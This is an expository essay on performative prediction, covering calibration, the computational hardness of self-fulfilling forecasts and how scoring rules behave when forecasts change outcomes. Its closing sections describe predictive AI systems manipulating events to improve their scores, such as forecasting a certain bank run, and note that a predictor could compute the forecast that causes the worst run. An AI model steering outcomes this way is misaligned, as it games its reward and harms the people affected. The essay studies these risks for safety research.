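| 0.1 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ | 10³⁰ |

These methods run in time polynomial in d but not in 1/ε, so they do not contradict Hazan and Kakade's result, which applies only to methods that are polynomial in both. Peng also proves, without relying on any unproven assumption, that every forecaster needs at least about d^(log(1/ε)) rounds to be ε-calibrated. If ε shrinks polynomially in d, as in Hazan and Kakade's theorem, this number grows faster than any polynomial in d, so randomised forecasters cannot reach such accuracy in polynomially many rounds either.

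The results also differ in what nature knows when it chooses the outcome. In Peng's model, it knows only the earlier forecasts. In Fishelson and Mohri's, it also knows the probability of each forecast that could be drawn today, but not which one is drawn. Neither result covers people who read the drawn forecast and respond to it.

That difference matters even at a fixed error. Suppose people respond to the drawn forecast through a continuous response map with many linked figures. To stay smoothly calibrated with a small fixed error on every figure, a forecaster would have to announce many forecasts that each have a small gap on every figure. Finding even one such forecast is PPAD-hard, by the Pure-Circuit construction described earlier. So no forecaster can do this in polynomial time for every response map unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

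### Forecasts of one number

The problem is much easier when each forecast is a single number, because repeatedly halving the range of possible forecasts can then replace the general search for a fixed point. *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes the task as a game against a sceptic who bets on the forecasts. In the bridge example, the sceptic can buy or sell tickets that pay £1 if the bridge jams, at a price equal to the forecast. Before the city announces the forecast, the sceptic must state how many tickets they would buy or sell at each price, and this number must vary continuously with the price.

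The city can always announce a forecast that keeps the sceptic from gaining, whether or not the bridge jams. If the sceptic would still buy tickets at £1, the city announces 100%, and the tickets cannot make a profit. If the sceptic would still sell at a price of zero, the city announces 0%. Otherwise the sceptic switches from buying to selling at some price in between, which the city finds by repeatedly halving the range of prices and then announces as its forecast. For example, a sceptic who wants 60 tickets at a price of zero and one fewer for each extra penny wants none at 60p, so the city announces 60%.

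Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, show how to turn this game into a forecasting method. Vovk and colleagues introduced the method in 2005. The forecaster imagines a sceptic who bets that past errors will repeat, and chooses a forecast at which the sceptic cannot gain. Over T rounds, the average error, weighted by any feature of the forecast or the situation that the forecaster chose to track, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The guarantee holds even if someone who knows the forecast chooses the outcome.

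The result depends heavily on which errors the forecaster tracks. If the average forecast only has to match the average outcome, Perdomo and Recht's rule forecasts whatever the previous outcome was. This is re-forecasting, which can match the averages while every forecast is badly wrong, as it did for the bridge.

### Forecasts that change people's outcomes

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) applies these methods to forecasts about individuals. Suppose a hospital predicts each patient's risk of heart disease, and the prediction affects the patient's treatment and therefore the risk. Perdomo assumes that the forecast can change the outcome but not the facts the forecast is based on, such as the patient's age, and that each outcome depends only on that patient's own facts and forecast. The dependence can take any form, including sudden jumps.

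The hospital forecasts outcomes for n patients one at a time with a method like Perdomo and Recht's, observing each outcome before making the next forecast. It keeps the n forecasting rules it used. For each later patient, it picks one of these rules at random and applies it.

Perdomo proves that this forecaster passes a given list of tests. Each test assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of facts and forecast, and requires the weighted average error to be close to zero. A test that gives everyone a weight of 1 checks only that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, which is all that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, asked for in 1954. Other tests can check patients over 60, or patients with a forecast of about 30%. With 100 tests whose weights vary continuously with the forecast, there is a 95% probability that after a million patients every weighted average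 error is at most about 2 percentage points. The computing time is polynomial in the number of patients and tests.

With yes/no outcomes and squared error, a suitable list of tests also makes the forecaster approximately performatively stable, meaning that no rule in a chosen comparison class would do noticeably better on the data that the forecaster generates. This is compatible with the PPAD-hardness of finding stable models because the two results concern different problems. The hard problem is to find a single list of parameters when all the data may depend on all the parameters at once. Perdomo's forecaster can randomise, does not have to belong to the comparison class, and affects each person only through one number.

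### Accuracy and good outcomes

A calibrated forecaster can still be useless on any particular day. If the bridge jams every other day, a city that always announces a 50% chance of a jam is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose a route. Announcing 100% before every jam and 0% before every clear day would also be perfectly calibrated, and would help drivers choose.

Calibration doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass every test of this kind and still have the largest squared error of any rule, when each rule is judged on the data it generates. For example, suppose a school tells each pupil their chance of passing an exam, and a higher forecast encourages them to work. If the forecast is x, the share who pass is 2x − 0.5, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

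If the school tells every pupil 50%, exactly half of them pass, so the forecast is calibrated. Its average squared error is 0.25, which is larger than for any other forecast given to every pupil. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are also calibrated and have zero error, because everyone fails when told 0% and everyone passes when told 100%.

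## What a predictor can do when it cannot find a consistent forecast

The school has an easy search because it publishes only one number. A predictor that publishes many linked numbers may run out of time before it finds a consistent forecast. The argument that this must sometimes happen has four premises:

1. The predictor may face any response map from a class in which finding a forecast with a gap of at most ε is PPAD-hard.
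2. The predictor's running time is polynomial.
3. No polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in PPAD.
4. The predictor always publishes a forecast.

If all four are true, the predictor publishes a forecast that misses by more than ε for at least one response map. Otherwise the predictor would be a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem. There must be infinitely many such maps, because a programmer could handle a finite number of exceptions by storing a good forecast for each.

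### How far the premises hold

The argument guarantees that some searches will fail, but these failures may be rare. Cryptographers can generate random instances that seem hard on average, but they have to build them around a long computation with no shortcut. Nobody has shown that traffic or bank withdrawals produce response maps like these. But even two-player games with payoffs of only 0 and 1 can be hard, so simple rules don't guarantee an easy search.

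A predictor can find a consistent forecast in many practical cases. If the forecast is a single number, the predictor can repeatedly halve the search interval. It can also repeatedly revise the forecast to account for people's reactions, which works when they react weakly enough (ρ below 1) or when their reactions reinforce the forecast and the grid is coarse.

A population of simple people can be hard to forecast. In the games used in the hardness proofs, each player only compares two payoffs, so a computer can quickly work out how everyone would respond to any given forecast. But finding a forecast that their responses would confirm is as hard as any problem in PPAD. A better model of how people react would not help, because the forecaster in these proofs already predicts every reaction perfectly. The players don't have to find a self-consistent forecast themselves. They only react to the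 one they are given, and if it is not self-consistent, their reactions make it false.

The second premise holds for any realistic machine, and faster hardware helps little. In a grid search with 100 values per figure, each extra figure multiplies the work by 100, so a computer that is a million times faster can handle only three more figures in the same time. The third premise is the conjecture discussed earlier. The fourth is a choice, and a predictor that cannot find a consistent forecast has several alternatives.

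### Stating the error

A predictor that can simulate people's reactions can run the simulation once to measure the gap between any forecast and the outcome it would produce. It could then publish the forecast with that gap as a margin of error. Readers would also react to the margin, which would change the gap, but accounting for this is much easier than finding a consistent forecast.

Suppose the city forecasts that 45% of drivers will take the bridge. If it states no margin, about 37.8% take it, and the forecast is off by about 7 points. Now suppose that, for each point of stated margin, 1% of drivers distrust the forecast, ignore it and split evenly between the bridge and the tunnel. With a margin of 6.5 points, 38.5% take the bridge, and the forecast is off by exactly the stated margin.

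The city can do the same for its 240 hourly figures if it publishes a single margin for the largest gap between forecast and outcome. That margin lies between 0 and 100 points, however many figures the forecast contains. If the largest gap changes continuously with the published margin, the city can find a margin that matches the gap by repeatedly halving the range of possible margins. A predictor can therefore state its error correctly even when it cannot find a consistent forecast, although the margin may be too wide to be useful.

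### What the alternatives cost

| Option | What the predictor has to compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| State a margin of error | One number | The margin may be very wide |
| Publish fewer figures | A consistent forecast of those figures | Readers lose detail |
| Limit the audience | The fixed point of a contraction, if the audience is small enough | Most people get no forecast, and a leak makes it wrong |
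| Withhold the forecast | Nothing | Nobody learns anything, and people may react to the silence |
| Forecast what would happen without publication | One simulation | The forecast is wrong once people act on it |
| Revise in public | Nothing, because the real outcomes replace the simulation | The early forecasts mislead people, and the revisions may never settle |

Publishing fewer figures makes a consistent forecast easier to find because the difficulty depends on what the predictor publishes, not on how complicated the world is. If the city forecasts only the total traffic on its ten bridges, drivers react to that total, and the city can find one that comes true by repeatedly halving the range of possible totals. But the total is little help to a driver choosing between bridges.

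Coarser categories can make things worse by leaving no announcement that comes true. Suppose the city announces only "quiet" or "busy", meaning below or above 50%, and drivers read these as 25% and 75%. After "quiet", 82% of drivers take the bridge, and after "busy", 3% do, so neither announcement comes true. Adding a third category for 30% to 60% solves this, because drivers read it as 45% and 37.8% take the bridge, which is within the announced range.

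Limiting the audience weakens the feedback. Suppose only 36% of drivers receive the forecast, and the rest always split evenly between the bridge and the tunnel. The outcome then moves only 36% as much as before, so L falls from 2.5 to 0.9 and re-forecasting converges to about 45.3%. Re-forecasting also converges for forecasts with any number of figures if the audience is less than 1/L of the population, using the original L. But if the 45.3% forecast leaked to every driver, only 37% would come. In a financial market, the few readers would also have an advantage over everyone else.

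Withholding a forecast can also affect the outcome. If a newspaper that rates a bank every week suddenly stops, depositors may infer that the bank is in trouble. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) therefore treats a refusal to answer as an announcement with its own outcome.

### Forecasting a world without the forecast

Stuart Armstrong proposed that AI systems built only to answer questions be trained on predictions that nobody sees. Training then doesn't reward the system for influencing events, because hidden predictions cannot affect them. The system learns to forecast what would happen if its forecast were not published, which requires no search for a fixed point. *Predictors as agents*, an online discussion of such systems, points out that these forecasts don't account for their own effects once people read them.

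In the bridge example, half the drivers might cross if the city published nothing. If it then announced 50%, only 27% would cross. Heitzig objects that anyone who asks for a forecast intends to read it, so the assumption that nobody will read it is false.

The objection is strong for drivers, who want to know how busy the bridge will be today. But a city deciding whether to publish forecasts needs to know what would happen without them, and a bank supervisor deciding whether to step in needs to know what would happen if it didn't. For them, the right forecast is the one that assumes no publication, as long as it is clearly labeled as such.

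### Reporting a set of forecasts

Heitzig proposes a different answer for AI systems that only make predictions, which is to report a set of forecasts chosen by a rule that leaves the system no discretion. When several forecasts are self-consistent, a system that reports only one of them influences which outcome happens, and a capable system might learn to use that influence.

Heitzig considers readers who narrow the reported set down and act on only part of it. The set must contain exactly the outcomes that can follow when readers adopt any subset of it, including the empty set, which stands for no answer. By Tarski's theorem, a smallest such set always exists. Requiring only that the outcome lie in the reported set would be too weak, because the range from 0% to 100% always meets that condition.

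For a single probability, the calculation can be simple. Suppose a startup's chance of success is 40% if the system declines to answer, and the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 80% and 90%. Suppose also that a higher forecast always makes success more likely, and that announcing an interval never produces a chance of success outside the range its individual values would produce. Repeatedly re-forecasting from 40% would then lead to 10%, so if the answer must be an interval, it runs from 10% to 40%.

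This interval omits the two optimistic forecasts. Heitzig's variant includes every self-consistent forecast and gives a range of 10% to 90%. In a worked example where ambiguity unsettles the founder, announcing that range leads to a 41% chance of success. Each rule determines what the system announces, but a person still has to decide which rule it follows.

Forecasting sets doesn't avoid the computational problem when there are many figures. Heitzig gives a finite version of the method with a guaranteed limit on the number of steps, but that limit grows exponentially with the number of figures. For two figures and an accuracy of 0.1, it is about 211 million.

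### If a laptop cannot find it, can the market?

The computer scientist Kamal Jain used the hardness results to criticize economics, remarking that if your laptop cannot find an equilibrium, neither can the market. DeLong (2016), in *Must-read*, quotes an article by Larry Hardesty in which Constantinos Daskalakis similarly concludes that the real markets game theorists model have probably not reached Nash equilibria, since these are intractable to compute in general.

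If this is right, a forecaster who wants to know what a market will do without a public forecast should simulate the traders rather than look for an equilibrium. But a public forecast that everyone believes still has to be an equilibrium to come true, so the forecaster would need to find one that the market had not reached by itself.

A market of a million traders with a laptop each is at most a million times faster than one laptop, and that speed-up allowed only three more figures in the grid search.

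Economists also argue that individuals may not behave optimally, but the market catches their mistakes. *Contradictions within economic theory* (2023), a blog post, describes this as the usual defence. But catching a mistake means acting on someone else's wrong forecast, which can produce new mistakes, as when drivers keep switching between the bridge and the tunnel. *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (DeCanio, 1979) argued that competition drives out producers with poor expectations only if good expectations are not too costly or difficult to form. If nobody can find a consistent forecast, there is no better-informed competitor to drive the others out.

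The strongest reply concerns the kind of market. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* reports a proof that no method of adapting to past play converges efficiently to even an approximate Nash equilibrium in every game. Economists who assume that players reach equilibrium therefore need to explain what is special about the game. They can do this for zero-sum games, where, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, players quickly reach an approximate equilibrium by choosing strategies at random, with a bias towards those that have worked well. A laptop can also solve these games by linear programming, so they are consistent with Jain's remark.

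Jain's remark also allows for markets that have settled for historical reasons. If prices have been stable for months, a forecaster can check with one simulation that publishing them would not change them, and then publish them. The difficulty returns when conditions change and everyone has to search for stable prices again.

### Spear and the limits of computability

A related question is whether people can learn from experience to make consistent forecasts. In economics, people have rational expectations if their price forecasts match the prices that their own behaviour produces, apart from unpredictable errors. *Learning Rational Expectations under Computability Constraints* (Spear, 1989) requires every forecasting rule and price rule in an economy to be computable, meaning that some program can carry it out.

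People can learn rational expectations in a broad class of economies if they have perfect information about the state of nature, meaning the underlying facts that help determine prices. They learn by inductive inference, revising their guess about the program behind the data until it no longer needs to change. If they lack perfect information, a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that they cannot learn rational expectations.

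In *Notes on Learning Rational Expectations under Computability Constraints*, Luna and Velupillai aim to clarify technical points in this work without questioning its basic message.

In the bounded-predictor argument, the only obstacle is time, because a forecaster who knows a continuous response map and its Lipschitz constant can always find an approximately consistent forecast by checking a fine enough grid. Spear's limit is different, since extra time doesn't help in his negative case. In his positive case, learning is guaranteed to succeed eventually, but the theory gives no limit on how long it takes.

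Other economists studied simpler learners. *Lessons from Learning to Have Rational Expectations* (Lindh, 1989) reviewed this literature and found that fully rational learning requires implausible assumptions about what people know at the start, while models of less rational learners often converge within certain limits. Marcet and Sargent (1989) gave conditions under which people who fit their beliefs to past data by least squares reach a fixed point.

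The simplest least-squares forecast is the average of past outcomes. If the city starts by announcing 50% for the bridge and then always announces the average outcome so far, its first five forecasts are 50%, 26.9%, 52.8%, 42.5% and 42.8%, and they converge to the consistent value of 42.9%.

### What training does

A machine-learning system learns in a similar way. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce its prediction error on past data, without requiring it to search for a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies systems that improve each prediction while treating the outcome as given, even though the prediction influenced it. If such a system reaches an equilibrium, its prediction is a fixed point.

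Which fixed point the predictor reaches depends on its first forecast, so it can reach a good or a bad outcome without anyone choosing between them. In the school example, where a forecast of x leads a share 2x − 0.5 to pass, suppose the school first forecasts 55% and then announces the average of past results. Its forecasts are 55%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and they continue towards 100%. If it starts at 45%, they fall towards zero. The third consistent forecast, 50%, is unstable, and the school would reach it only by starting there.

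Training can't avoid the hardness results either. If training and publication always led to a small gap within polynomially many rounds, even for forecasts of many linked figures, simulating the process would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. Unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, the trained predictor will still make large errors on some response maps after any practical number of rounds.

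Other training methods reward a predictor for influencing what it predicts. If engineers try many random parameter settings and keep the one that performs best after its predictions have taken effect, they favour settings whose predictions make the world easier to predict. *Predictors as agents* contrasts this with gradient training, which improves predictions in small steps and doesn't necessarily favour such settings. Treutlein and Hudson warn that the effect can return in a less obvious way, for example if engineers select among learning algorithms by their total accuracy over a long run.

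### What scoring rules reward

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the forecast and what happened. It is strictly proper if the forecaster can get the highest expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most of the theory assumes the forecast cannot influence the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

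Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped the assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability p of a run on a bank, and the actual probability is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The following table gives the average squared error of these and two others.

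| Forecast | Actual probability of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, but the forecast with the best score is that a run is certain, which is about five percentage points too high. This forecast makes a run far more likely than a forecast of 10% would, and it scores well because an almost certain event is easier to predict.

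A response map with a single consistent forecast can have the same problem, even if re-forecasting converges. For the bank that predicted missed payments, the predictions with the smallest squared error were not the ones that came true. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has such cases. They also prove that, for a broad class of randomly drawn response maps, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at the edge of the range.

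The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. With squared error and a yes/no event, the best-scoring probability misses by at most L/2, where L measures that influence, so an L of 0.1 allows an error of up to five percentage points. The researchers also simulated events with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random linear response maps. In the 948 cases that finished in time, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the outcome probabilities it produced averaged 0.10.

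For yes/no events, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if L is known, but it has to penalize errors very unevenly. With an L of 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, it penalizes a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. A system trained this way might be much worse at forecasting probabilities near 1/2. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes another class of rules that discourage manipulation, in a model that includes audits.

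With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response map with a given L. Finding a consistent forecast is also harder in this case, but that is a separate problem, because a predictor with unlimited computing power could find every fixed point and still get a better score by publishing something else.

### Predictive AI and the choice among fixed points

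*Conditioning Predictive Models* assumes that a predictive model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as it can without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. This rules out some long-term manipulation, but a myopic model could still forecast that a bank run is certain, because that forecast improves its own score by changing the outcome.

Heitzig describes a 2026 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that separates prediction from publication. One component, the Predictor, estimates what would follow if a given forecast were published, and its training includes no reward for the consequences. Another, the Scaffold, decides what to publish using criteria that people have written in advance and can audit. These criteria may include a small gap and a low predicted probability of harm.

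In this design the Predictor computes the response map, and the Scaffold searches for a fixed point. The search is no easier for the Scaffold. It can quickly check the gap of any candidate, but when a forecast contains many linked figures, it may have no candidate with a small gap. It then has the same options as the city, including giving a forecast with a stated margin of error or giving no forecast at all.

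### Whether hardness protects people

A predictor can find a consistent probability for a single yes/no event by repeatedly halving the search range, so the difficulty of finding consistent forecasts in general does not protect people from harmful self-fulfilling forecasts of such events. In the newspaper example, the predictor can find all three consistent probabilities by testing every whole percentage.

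Self-reinforcing responses, which include the most familiar harmful cases such as bank runs, offer little protection either. With 20 banks and forecasts in whole percentages, a predictor can start with a forecast of 0% at every bank and repeatedly replace it with the simulated result. This finds the mildest consistent forecast within about 2,000 tests on a simulator. Starting from 100% at every bank finds the most severe one just as easily. A predictor that wanted to cause the worst possible run could therefore work out which forecast to publish.

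A forecast can be harmful without being consistent. For example, the forecast that a run is certain is not a fixed point, but the probability of a run after it is 94.6%. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly warns that attempts by question-answering AI systems to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they never end in a fixed point. Such a system only has to find a forecast that shifts events in a predictable direction, and the hardness results do not show that this is difficult.
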